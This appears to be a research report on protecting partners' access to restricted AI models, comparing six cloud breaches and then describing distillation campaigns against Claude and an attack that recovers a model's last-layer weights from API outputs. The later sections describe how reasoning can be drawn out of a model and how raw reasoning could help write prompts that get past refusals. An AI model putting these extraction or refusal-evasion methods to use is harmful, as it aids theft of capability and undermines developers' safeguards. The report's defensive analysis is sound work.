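A lab that suspects a partner's access has fallen into the wrong hands should be able to do the following without affecting other partners:

- Remove the partner's entitlement to one restricted model.
- Disable a single tester or program at the partner.
- Cancel tokens already issued, or deny every request made with them.
- Stop the partner's administrators from creating new keys or rules, in case the thief controls an administrator's account.
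- Reach a named person at the partner by phone, since the thief may be reading their email.

The lab has to prepare most of this in advance. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends writing the blocking policy before any incident and leaving the user's name blank, so that staff only have to fill it in during an emergency. AWS also advises blocking the individual identity instead of the whole role, because blocking the role would cut off everyone else in it. Somebody with the right permissions also has to be awake, as LiteLLM's delay with Docker showed. A lab could test this by cutting off a dummy partner at three in the morning and timing how long it takes.

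Fast shutdowns will sometimes hit honest evaluators. A lab should cut off access when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that the shutdown would prevent, and C is the harm done by shutting out an honest partner. In the previous section's invented example, 9 of 1,009 alarms were real, so a shutdown after a single alarm would be worthwhile only if H were more than 111 times C. With two independent detectors, 8 of 18 alarms were real, so H would only need to be more than 1.25 times C.

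The lab can't do much about H during an incident, but it can keep C small by pausing one model for an hour instead of suspending the whole account for a week. One hour is about 0.6 per cent of a week-long test, though the evaluator may lose more time if the pause ruins an agent's two-day run and it has to be restarted. Even so, for a model without its safeguards, H could easily outweigh the loss of 111 hours of testing, so a short pause after one credible alarm seems justified.

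The lab should also tell the evaluator that it has withdrawn access. Otherwise the evaluator might mistake the refusals for server errors and spend the day debugging their own software. If the alarm was false, the lab can restore the entitlement and add the lost time to the end of the test, which causes the lab little trouble unless the release date is already fixed.

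## What do breaches of cloud services show about which controls limit damage?

Six incidents involving AI models are too few to compare controls, and several of the companies have published little. Cloud services, which store data and run software for other companies, have been losing credentials for longer, and some of their breaches led to court cases, regulatory filings or an official inquiry. Six cloud breaches are documented in enough detail to show what several of the controls did: Capital One (2019), CircleCI (2022–23), Microsoft (2023), Snowflake's customers (2024), Salesloft Drift (2025) and Vercel (2026).

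### Passwords and login codes

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024, thieves used stolen usernames and passwords to get into the accounts of at least 165 of its customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* puts the ransoms at over $2.5 million and the victim companies' losses at over $9.5 million. It doesn't name the provider, which Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) identifies as Snowflake.

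Malware had collected most of the passwords from computers outside Snowflake, in some cases as early as 2020. At least 79.7 per cent of the affected accounts had credentials that had been exposed before the campaign, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that the accounts didn't require a second login step, many customers hadn't changed their passwords for up to four years, and nobody had limited logins to trusted network addresses, as TechTarget reports. Any one of these three controls would probably have stopped many of the logins.

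One of the victims was the phone company AT&T, which lost call and text records for about 110 million people. Only a username and password protected the database, Krebs on Security (2024) reported. In a filing with the US financial regulator, AT&T (2024) said it learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, and that it responded immediately. But the copying ran from 14 to 25 April, continuing for six days after AT&T learned of the claim. AT&T may not have known at first where the data had come from. Mandiant had the same difficulty with a stolen database that it began investigating on 19 April. By 14 May it had identified several affected Snowflake customers, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks*.

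The thieves also got into a former Snowflake employee's demonstration account, which had no second login step either. Snowflake (2024) said the account held no sensitive data and was not connected to its corporate or production systems, which did have a second login step. The same weakness that exposed AT&T's records did Snowflake almost no harm here because this account gave access to very little.

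Snowflake made a second login step the default for human users in customer accounts created from October 2024. It exempted service users, the logins that programs use, because a program can't approve a login on a phone. API keys also lack this second step.

Whether a second login step stops a thief depends partly on its type. The closest thing to a natural experiment came in the summer of 2022, when the same phishing campaign hit Cloudflare and Twilio, a company that sends texts and phone calls for other companies' apps. Employees at both received text messages linking to a fake copy of their employer's login page. The page asked for their password and the temporary code from their phone, and sent both to the attackers immediately, so the attackers could use them before the code expired.

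Cloudflare reported that at least 76 of its employees received the phishing messages on 20 July and that three entered their passwords. The attackers tried those passwords but failed to log in because Cloudflare also required a physical security key. Such a key signs only for the real site, so employees had no code to enter on the fake page. The attackers did get into Twilio, which discovered the breach on 4 August. Twilio eventually counted 209 affected customers and 93 affected users of Authy, its login-code app. It then gave physical keys to all its employees.

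People at both companies fell for the messages, which makes the comparison unusually fair, but the companies differed in other ways. Cloudflare also blocked the fake site and reset the three passwords quickly, for example. The case for physical keys therefore rests more on how they are known to work than on the two outcomes. Across the wider campaign, login codes didn't stop people from giving the attackers their details. The security company Group-IB found that the attackers had collected login details for 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations, including 5,441 records with login codes.

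Cloudflare's physical security keys protected only its login page, so an intruder was able to get into some of its systems with service credentials that didn't require a key.

### Access that has already passed the login

CircleCI builds and tests software for its customers, and stores the keys and tokens that this work requires. On 16 December 2022, malware infected the laptop of one of its engineers, and the antivirus software didn't detect it. The malware stole the session cookie that kept the engineer logged in. The thief could use the cookie without completing two-factor login because the engineer had already done so.

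The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the thief could create them too. According to CircleCI, the thief looked around on 19 December and copied customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the thief took the decryption keys from a running program.

A customer noticed suspicious activity on its GitHub account and told CircleCI on 29 December. The response was slow in places:

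- On 31 December, CircleCI began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens. GitHub's rate limits slowed the work, which took until 7 January.
- On 4 January, after working out how the thief had got in, it shut off the engineer's access.
- Early on 5 January, two weeks after the copying, it told all its customers to replace their secrets.

Fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems when CircleCI published its account. That count is weak evidence of how many break-ins there were, because the thief would have used the stolen keys at other companies, where CircleCI couldn't see them being used, and some victims may not have noticed.

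Requiring another login step before anyone creates a production token would have been a better obstacle than shorter sessions, especially if that step needed a physical key. If sessions had expired daily, the stolen one might have been useless by the time the thief first appeared in CircleCI's systems, three days after the infection. But the malware was apparently still on the laptop and could have copied the next session as well. CircleCI added extra login steps for production access afterwards.

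OAuth tokens, which let one service act on a user's account at another, also work without a new login. Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft, held such tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. According to press reports, more than 700 organisations might be affected.

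Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, two days after the last theft that Larsen and colleagues knew of. A few customers had also connected Drift to their email, and on 9 August the thief used the email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had linked to Drift, so the thief couldn't open any other mailbox at the same company. Google confirmed the email theft on 28 August and revoked the email tokens, which the earlier revocation apparently hadn't covered.

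The login company Okta used Drift too, and reported that the thief tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Salesforce customers without such a restriction accepted requests from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In some ways this comparison is better than the one between Cloudflare and Twilio, because the thief, the tool and the type of token were the same.

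Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026) traces a breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, to an employee of Context.ai, a small AI company. In February 2026, the employee downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox and infected a computer with malware. Context.ai blocked an intruder from its AWS account in March but didn't realise that the intruder had also taken OAuth tokens.

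A Vercel employee used Context.ai's tool. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker used access gained through the tool to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and from there entered Vercel's internal systems. The attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. Vercel calls the affected variables "non-sensitive", which is misleading because the term only means that customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, and they could include API keys and database passwords.

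Vercel prevents the values of variables marked sensitive from being read later. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any of these values. Vercel's current bulletin doesn't repeat this statement, so the claim deserves some caution. If it's right, this one setting protected the customers who had switched it on from an attacker whom Vercel considered highly sophisticated.

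Vercel hasn't published how many customers lost secrets or how long the attacker was inside before anyone noticed. Trend Micro describes the number of affected customers as reportedly limited. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project wouldn't protect them, because the attacker could still use the stolen secrets to get into their other systems.

### Temporary credentials and signing keys

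In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data about roughly 106 million people from the US bank Capital One. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, Thompson found a misconfigured firewall on one of the bank's AWS servers and used it to obtain the server's temporary credentials. Those credentials belonged to a role that could list and read the bank's stored files. Thompson later posted a file online that listed more than 700 of the bank's folders and contained commands that could copy data from some of them.

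Temporary AWS credentials like these usually last only hours, but that made little difference. Thompson needed little time and could have used the same flaw to get new credentials when the old ones expired. The role's permissions mattered far more, because they let a firewall read credit card applications, which it had no obvious need to do.

The requests came through Tor and a service that hides a user's address, and they listed the bank's folders, which the role didn't normally do. Both were strong warning signs, and AWS had logged the activity, but nobody at the bank acted on it. On 17 July, 117 days after the main theft began, an outsider emailed Capital One a link to a GitHub page where Thompson had posted the commands. The FBI arrested Thompson 12 days later. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020.

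Encryption didn't protect Capital One's files because the stolen role could decrypt them. But the company had also replaced most of the Social Security numbers and account numbers with meaningless substitutes, which the role couldn't convert back. The attacker still got about 140,000 Social Security numbers from a data set that covered about 100 million Americans.

A signing key is more dangerous than any of these, because whoever has it can create new credentials. Microsoft's login system signs a token for each user who logs in, and its email service accepts the token if the signature is valid. In May 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which has ties to the Chinese government, began signing its own tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

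The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that the key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but an error in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it work for company and government accounts too.

The key should also have been out of use. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys for personal accounts after a major outage linked to replacing them by hand. It had no automatic warning about old keys.

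The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after the first known access. It paid for an expensive Microsoft licence that included a log of programs reading mailboxes, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual activity in that log. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated this one and contacted Microsoft the next day.

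The Commerce Department didn't have that licence. When Microsoft told it about the breach on 23 June, the department couldn't get records for earlier weeks because Microsoft had never collected them. Microsoft first dated the theft from the department to 21 June, but later logs showed that the first access was on 6 June.

Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Almost immediately, it saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which is good evidence that the revocation had worked. Microsoft no longer signed anything with the key, so any new attempt to use it had to come from the intruder. An AI lab could likewise detect intruders by recording who still tries a leaked API key after it is revoked.

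By then the group had read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. It had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### The six breaches side by side

| Breach | Credential and lifetime | What it opened | Time to detection | Who noticed | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Temporary role credentials, usually hours | Stored files, including credit card applications | 117 days | An outsider | About 106 million people |
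| CircleCI | Login session, lifetime not published | Production systems | 13 days after infection | A customer | All customers had to replace secrets; fewer than 5 reported misuse |
| Microsoft | Signing key, 7 years old | Nearly any Exchange Online mailbox | About a month | The State Department | 22 organisations, 503 personal accounts |
| Snowflake | Passwords, up to 4 years old | One customer's data each | 5 days at AT&T | AT&T learned of a thief's claim | At least 165 companies |
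| Salesloft Drift | OAuth tokens, lifetime not published | Linked Salesforce and Google accounts | At most 12 days for Salesforce | Not clear | Reportedly over 700 organisations |
| Vercel | OAuth tokens, then employee accounts | Variables not marked sensitive | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The detection times aren't strictly comparable, because CircleCI's is measured from when the laptop was infected and the others from the first known misuse. The Justice Department dates the Snowflake scheme from February 2024, two months before the earliest activity Mandiant found, so the thieves may have gone unnoticed for much longer at some companies.

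The source of the first warning is known in four cases. A customer raised the alarm in two, an outsider did in one, and in AT&T's case a thief had claimed to have the data. None of these warnings came from monitoring by the company that had lost control of the credential.

The thieves had usually finished before the credential stopped working. Thompson copied most of the bank's data in two days, and CircleCI's intruder copied its secrets a week before the customer's warning. The Drift tokens still worked for two days after the last known Salesforce theft. Revocation clearly interrupted an intruder only at Microsoft, where the group wanted new emails as they arrived. At AT&T, faster revocation could have ended the copying in about half the time.

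### Which controls keep thieves out, and which limit the damage?

The next table shows how each control fared. "Worked" means the control visibly limited the breach, and "bypassed" means it existed but the thief got round it. Some entries are judgement calls, especially where a company published little.

| Control | Capital One | CircleCI | Microsoft | Snowflake | Drift | Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
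| Narrow scope | Absent | Absent | Bypassed | Unclear | Worked for email | Worked for sensitive variables, reportedly |
| Short lifetime | Bypassed | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Phishing-resistant login | Irrelevant | Bypassed or absent | Irrelevant | Absent | Irrelevant | Unclear |
| Network restriction | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent at victims, worked at Okta | Unclear |
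| Logging | Present but unwatched | Helped afterwards | Worked at the State Department | Unclear | Helped afterwards | Helped afterwards |
| Fast revocation | Too late to matter | Absent | Worked after 8 days | Absent at AT&T | Too late for most data | Unclear |
| Separation of environments | Absent | Bypassed | Bypassed | Worked for the demo account | Absent | Bypassed |

Phishing-resistant login stops only attackers who come in through the login page. It would have stopped the Snowflake thieves, and it did stop the attackers who targeted Cloudflare. It did not help against attackers who got credentials from a server, used a stolen integration token or signed a token with Microsoft's key. But counting incidents understates its value, because the Snowflake campaign counts as one incident and involved at least 165 separate break-ins.

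Network restrictions were missing in more of these breaches than any other control that could have kept the thief out. They also block the use of more kinds of stolen credentials than a physical key does, including passwords, session cookies and OAuth tokens, provided that the thief has to connect from somewhere new. Okta's experience is direct evidence of this. In the Microsoft case, Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets to blend in, which could defeat a rule that checks only for foreign connections, but not one that allows only a short list of exact addresses.

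A credential with a short lifetime may expire before a thief uses it, which prevents entry, or while the thief is using it, which limits the damage. Short lifetimes work well against the theft of credentials that are used much later, such as the Snowflake passwords that malware had stolen years earlier. They do little against a thief who acts within hours or who can obtain a new credential, as Thompson could, so a one-hour expiry is a poor reason to let a role read every file.

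Narrowly scoped access and separation limit the damage an intruder can do after getting in, and they did so in four of these cases. Snowflake's demo account gave access to nothing important, the Drift email tokens gave access only to linked mailboxes, Vercel's sensitive variables reportedly stayed secret, and most of Capital One's Social Security numbers were useless to the thief. None of these protections required anyone to notice the intrusion. METR's separation of its keys worked in the same way.

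Boundaries fail when the provider's software doesn't enforce them. Microsoft meant to separate personal accounts from those of organisations, and CircleCI presumably didn't intend an engineer's laptop to give access to its customers' keys. So a partner should test a boundary by trying to cross it. For example, an evaluator can request a restricted model using a key that shouldn't give access to it, and check that the server refuses.

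Logging limits damage only when somebody acts on the logs. Capital One had records of the theft for almost four months before it looked at them. The State Department had the log, an alert rule suited to its own normal traffic, and staff who took seriously an alarm that might have been false. At Drift and Vercel, logs mainly helped to work out afterwards who had lost what. The Drift thief deleted the records of the export jobs but couldn't change the underlying logs, so those survived.

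The table leaves out encryption of stored data. Three of the companies here relied on it (Capital One, CircleCI and Vercel), and in each case the thieves found a way to decrypt the data they had reached. Encryption protects data well when a disk is stolen, but not when the thief controls an account or program that can read the data.

### How far can six breaches be trusted?

Published accounts of breaches mostly describe failures, so they give a distorted picture of which controls work. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 companies use a control that cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Each year, about 18 companies with the control and 10 without it would be breached, so most of the breached companies would have the control even though it greatly reduces the risk.

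900 × 0.02 = 18 breaches with the control

100 × 0.10 = 10 breaches without it

Someone who studied only the breaches would find that thieves had bypassed the control in 18 of 28 cases, or 64 per cent. The control would look nearly useless, although it prevents four-fifths of the breaches that would otherwise happen. A control can also look more effective than it is. If hardly any company uses it, it will be absent from nearly every breach, whether or not it would have helped. This may make network restrictions look more effective in the table than they are.

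Measuring the true effect requires knowing how many companies thieves attacked without success, and companies rarely publish that. Cloudflare and Okta did describe failed attacks, but both sell security products and benefit from showing that their own defences worked. This doesn't make their accounts false, but successful defences at companies without that incentive are probably missing from the record.

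Victims' accounts of their failures can be wrong too. In September 2023, Microsoft said that Storm-0558 had probably obtained the signing key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key had ever been in such a file, but didn't correct the explanation until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft, after investigating 46 hypotheses, still didn't know how the group got the key.

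Early estimates of the damage were often too low. Larsen and colleagues widened their warning two days after publishing it because the Drift theft went beyond Salesforce. Vercel found more affected accounts when it looked further, and Microsoft told Britain's cyber security agency about three affected accounts, then found more victims. A lab that hears from a partner about one lost key should probably treat that as the minimum loss.

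The Board listed eight mechanisms and said that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the Microsoft breach. Any such claim is also a guess about what the thief would have done next, but several of these are convincing. If Microsoft had kept a record of every token it issued and checked incoming tokens against it, forged tokens would have failed. If it had retired the 2016 key in 2021, nobody could have used that key in 2023.

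But the second claim depends on how the group got the key. If the group stole it once, in 2021 or earlier, retiring the key would have ended the problem. If the group had a way to keep stealing keys, it could have stolen the replacement too. Microsoft did not find out how the group got the key, so either is possible.

Another of the eight is binding a token to one session or request, so that a thief can't reuse a copy. Storm-0558 made its own tokens instead of copying existing ones, so binding might not have stopped it. The Board argues for binding partly because it would have helped the investigation. Microsoft initially suspected token theft, so British officials spent two days collecting victims' devices, which would have been unnecessary if the system had ruled out such theft.

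Thieves also adapt, as Storm-0558 did when it turned to phishing. Krebs on Security reports that the Snowflake thieves targeted accounts that didn't enforce a second login step. If one more customer had enforced it, the thieves might only have moved on to another customer, but if every customer had, they would have needed another method. The benefit of a control to one company is therefore a poor measure of the benefit of requiring it for everyone, which is an argument for safe defaults.

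The number of victims is also a poor measure of how well a control works. Storm-0558 could have opened millions of mailboxes, and its own choice, rather than any of Microsoft's defences, kept the number to a few hundred. Microsoft thought that the group was balancing the information it wanted against the risk of discovery.

Despite these problems, the six breaches can show that a particular mechanism is possible, such as a thief using a session after its owner has passed two-factor login. They can also refute a general claim. The Capital One breach is enough to show that temporary credentials don't by themselves prevent a very large theft. But six breaches can't show what share of thefts network restrictions prevent.

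### How does a model endpoint differ?

AI labs and evaluators can be breached in much the same ways as cloud services, because they also use passwords, session cookies, OAuth tokens, API keys and cloud roles, and connect their accounts to outside tools. An evaluator who stores a lab's key at a service like CircleCI or Vercel could lose it the same way those companies' customers lost theirs. The thief in the Drift breach was already searching sales records for other keys.

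The main difference is that most of these thieves wanted stored data, and revoking the credential couldn't recover what they had already copied. A thief who uses a model through an endpoint loses access when the credential stops working. Fast revocation and short credential lifetimes should therefore be worth more to an AI lab than they were to Capital One. In the rough formula for the harm from a lost key, the hours until the key stops working matter more when the harm comes steadily than when the thief can take everything on the first day.

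Rate limits should also be more useful for models than for stored records. Thompson could copy a bank's records almost as fast as the network allowed, but a model takes time to produce each answer, and the lab already counts the words. A cap can greatly reduce the loss, as with METR's stolen key, unless the thief needs only a few answers.

Some protections for stored data have no good counterpart for AI models. Capital One could replace Social Security numbers with substitutes because the firewall never needed the real ones. But an evaluator can't measure a dangerous ability if the lab has replaced it with a harmless substitute, so the lab can only decide which model a particular key gives access to, and with which safeguards.

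The distinction between stealing data and stealing capability is imperfect. Prosecutors showed that Thompson also used other companies' cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, which is theft of computing power rather than records. A thief with an evaluator's login may want the stored transcripts more than the model.

Storm-0558 is probably the closest match for a careful thief of model access. It chose its targets, kept returning for new material and had no reason to reveal itself. Thompson, by contrast, posted the method on GitHub, and the Snowflake thieves had to contact their victims to demand money. Someone who uses a restricted model to write malware never has to contact the lab, so the lab would have to notice the misuse in its own traffic or hear about it from a partner as watchful as the State Department was.

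## What can be copied from a model through its endpoint?

Revoking a stolen key ends the thief's use of the model, but the thief keeps every answer they have saved. Some answers are useful on their own, such as a working attack on a piece of software. Others show what an unreleased model can do. A rival lab could put 500 test questions to the model in an afternoon and learn how far ahead its developer is. A larger set of answers can be used to train another model. In special cases, researchers have calculated some of a model's weights from its outputs.

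### How answers become training data

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a smaller one. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling someone else's model isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

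The basic method has four steps:

1. Write prompts that cover the skill the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Discard poor answers, for example by running the code they contain or having another model score them.
4. Train the student to reproduce the rest.

In the last step, the student tries to predict each token of the teacher's answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its loss:

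loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds about 0.7.

This formula doesn't include the teacher's weights, so a distiller needs only text. In a November 2024 paper described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused many times.

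A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, or write thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on. In both cases, the student may learn solutions that the teacher never wrote.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

A student model trained on the question "What is 17 × 24?" and the answer "408" could just memorise the number. If the example also shows that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student can learn a method that works for other numbers. For a hard problem in mathematics or programming, the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens and the answer to a few lines, so most of what the student could learn is in the reasoning, which labs usually hide.

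Distillers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a reconstruction and may differ from what Claude wrote before answering. It can still be good training data, because a student model can learn a working method from it even if the teacher model didn't use that method.

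Someone with a key that returns the raw reasoning doesn't need such tricks. Some outside evaluators have these keys, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and their saved transcripts also contain the raw reasoning. The reasoning may also show a thief how the model decides what to refuse, which could help the thief write a prompt that gets past the refusal.

Anthropic has built detectors for requests that try to draw out a model's reasoning. These detectors will probably flag evaluators by mistake, since evaluators often check whether a model is hiding something by asking it to explain itself.

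### What the student does and doesn't learn

The Frontier Model Forum writes that distillation can involve "minimal performance loss", while Reuters reports that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wrote in an April memorandum that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Both views can be right, since a student model may match its teacher on the narrow tasks in its training data and do much worse elsewhere. A small student may also lack the capacity to learn everything the teacher can do.

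Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power either. The student model still has to be large enough to learn the skill, and training it takes chips. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This claim supports the case for export controls on chips, which Anthropic favors, but it is probably true.

Anthropic also says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Its account includes no tests of this, but the claim is plausible. Classifiers run on the developer's servers as separate programs, so a student can't learn them from the answers. A student could learn to refuse harmful requests if its training data contained refusals, but a distiller can delete those examples.

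Safeguards limit what the distiller can collect. If the teacher refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, the data won't include that explanation, but it will still include general programming skill, which may help with the same attack. A distiller with a stolen key to a helpful-only model could collect the forbidden answers directly.

### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, presumably meaning a prompt and its answer:

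- MiniMax had more than 13 million, aimed at agentic coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot AI had more than 3.4 million, aimed at reasoning, coding and computer use, among other skills.
- DeepSeek had more than 150,000, some of which used Claude as a grader.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A lab this quick to switch would presumably value access to a new model even more a month before its release.

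Claude isn't sold in China, so the labs used services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. A single prompt, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, could look harmless. The campaigns became recognizable when tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

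In a later, larger case, Anthropic said in a letter that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Google's published example was much smaller, at 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

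These campaigns reportedly relied mainly on accounts opened under false pretences, not on keys stolen from approved partners, so even perfect protection of partners' keys would not have prevented most of this distillation. But a fraudulent ordinary account shouldn't give access to a pre-release model. A distiller who wants such a model has to steal a partner's access, persuade an insider to share it, or pass the vetting under a false identity. The last is a real possibility, because Anthropic named security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up accounts as the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. It says it has strengthened the checks on all of them.

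### How much does distillation explain?

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. They add that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

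According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through the labs' own APIs, cloud providers and proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri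 Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

The published evidence shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but not how much it contributed to the resulting models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the two. Counting exchanges is a poor substitute, since nobody argues that MiniMax gained 87 times as much as DeepSeek, even though Anthropic attributed about 87 times as many exchanges to it.

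The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list makes more sense if it includes later versions of R1 and V3. For Moonshot, the agencies list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so not everything on the list required improper access.

The agencies advise labs to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could harm evaluators. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. An evaluator who sends thousands of similar prompts about one narrow ability looks a lot like a distiller, and altered answers would ruin the test results. According to The Next Web, the agencies do suggest telling legitimate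 researchers. For a pre-release evaluation, it would be safer to turn the alteration off for that partner and rely on a cap.

### What would $600,000 of stolen usage buy?

METR's stolen credits give a rough idea of how much training data one lost key could produce. This is only an illustration, since METR hasn't named the models the thief used or said what they were used for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the input were free, the calculation would be:

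$600,000 ÷ $40 × 1 million = 15 billion output tokens

That is on the scale of the "billions of tokens" in the agencies' accusation, which covers six companies over almost two years. Labs usually charge for hidden reasoning as output, so a thief who couldn't see it would keep fewer tokens than this.

Input also costs money. An exchange with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs $0.008 + $0.08 = $0.088, so $600,000 buys about 6.8 million exchanges, twice the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. If each exchange instead had 20,000 tokens of input, as an agent's might, the same money would buy 2.5 million.

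The next table shows what each known collection would cost at 8.8 cents per exchange. It also shows how long a thief would need at the average pace of METR's thief, about $28,600 a day, and under the $2,000 daily cap from the earlier example.

| Collection | Size | Cost | Days at the METR thief's pace | Days under a $2,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's o1 answers | About 5,000 | $440 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
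| Google's Gemini case | 100,000 | $8,800 | Under 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $13,200 | Under 1 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $299,000 | 10 | 150 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $1.1 million | 40 | 572 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $2.5 million | 89 | 1,267 |

A $2,000 cap would make it impractical to run the largest campaigns through one key, but it would hardly slow someone who wanted a few thousand well-chosen answers. Those may be enough to teach a model a narrow skill, which is what the Shanghai researchers were trying to do.

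The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. The table puts the exchanges that Anthropic counted at $13,200, which would barely change the total. The agencies' objection matters much only if DeepSeek took far more from other labs, or if the "true cost" includes what the American labs spent on building the teacher models.

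### Calculating weights from answers

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the actual weights of OpenAI models through the ordinary API, with OpenAI's permission. They describe the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

The attack targets the model's last layer. By then, the model has summarised the text so far as a list of h numbers. It multiplies them by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The attack exploits the difference in size between the vocabulary, which has perhaps 100,000 tokens, and the list, which has a few thousand numbers.

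If h were only 2, every set of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two sets. Someone who collected three sets would find that the third was a combination of the others, and would know that h is 2. In general, an attacker collects more than h sets, puts them together in a matrix Q, and counts how many are independent:

h = rank(Q)

A standard decomposition of Q then gives W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker therefore has the last layer's weights multiplied by G, but can't work out G from the scores alone.

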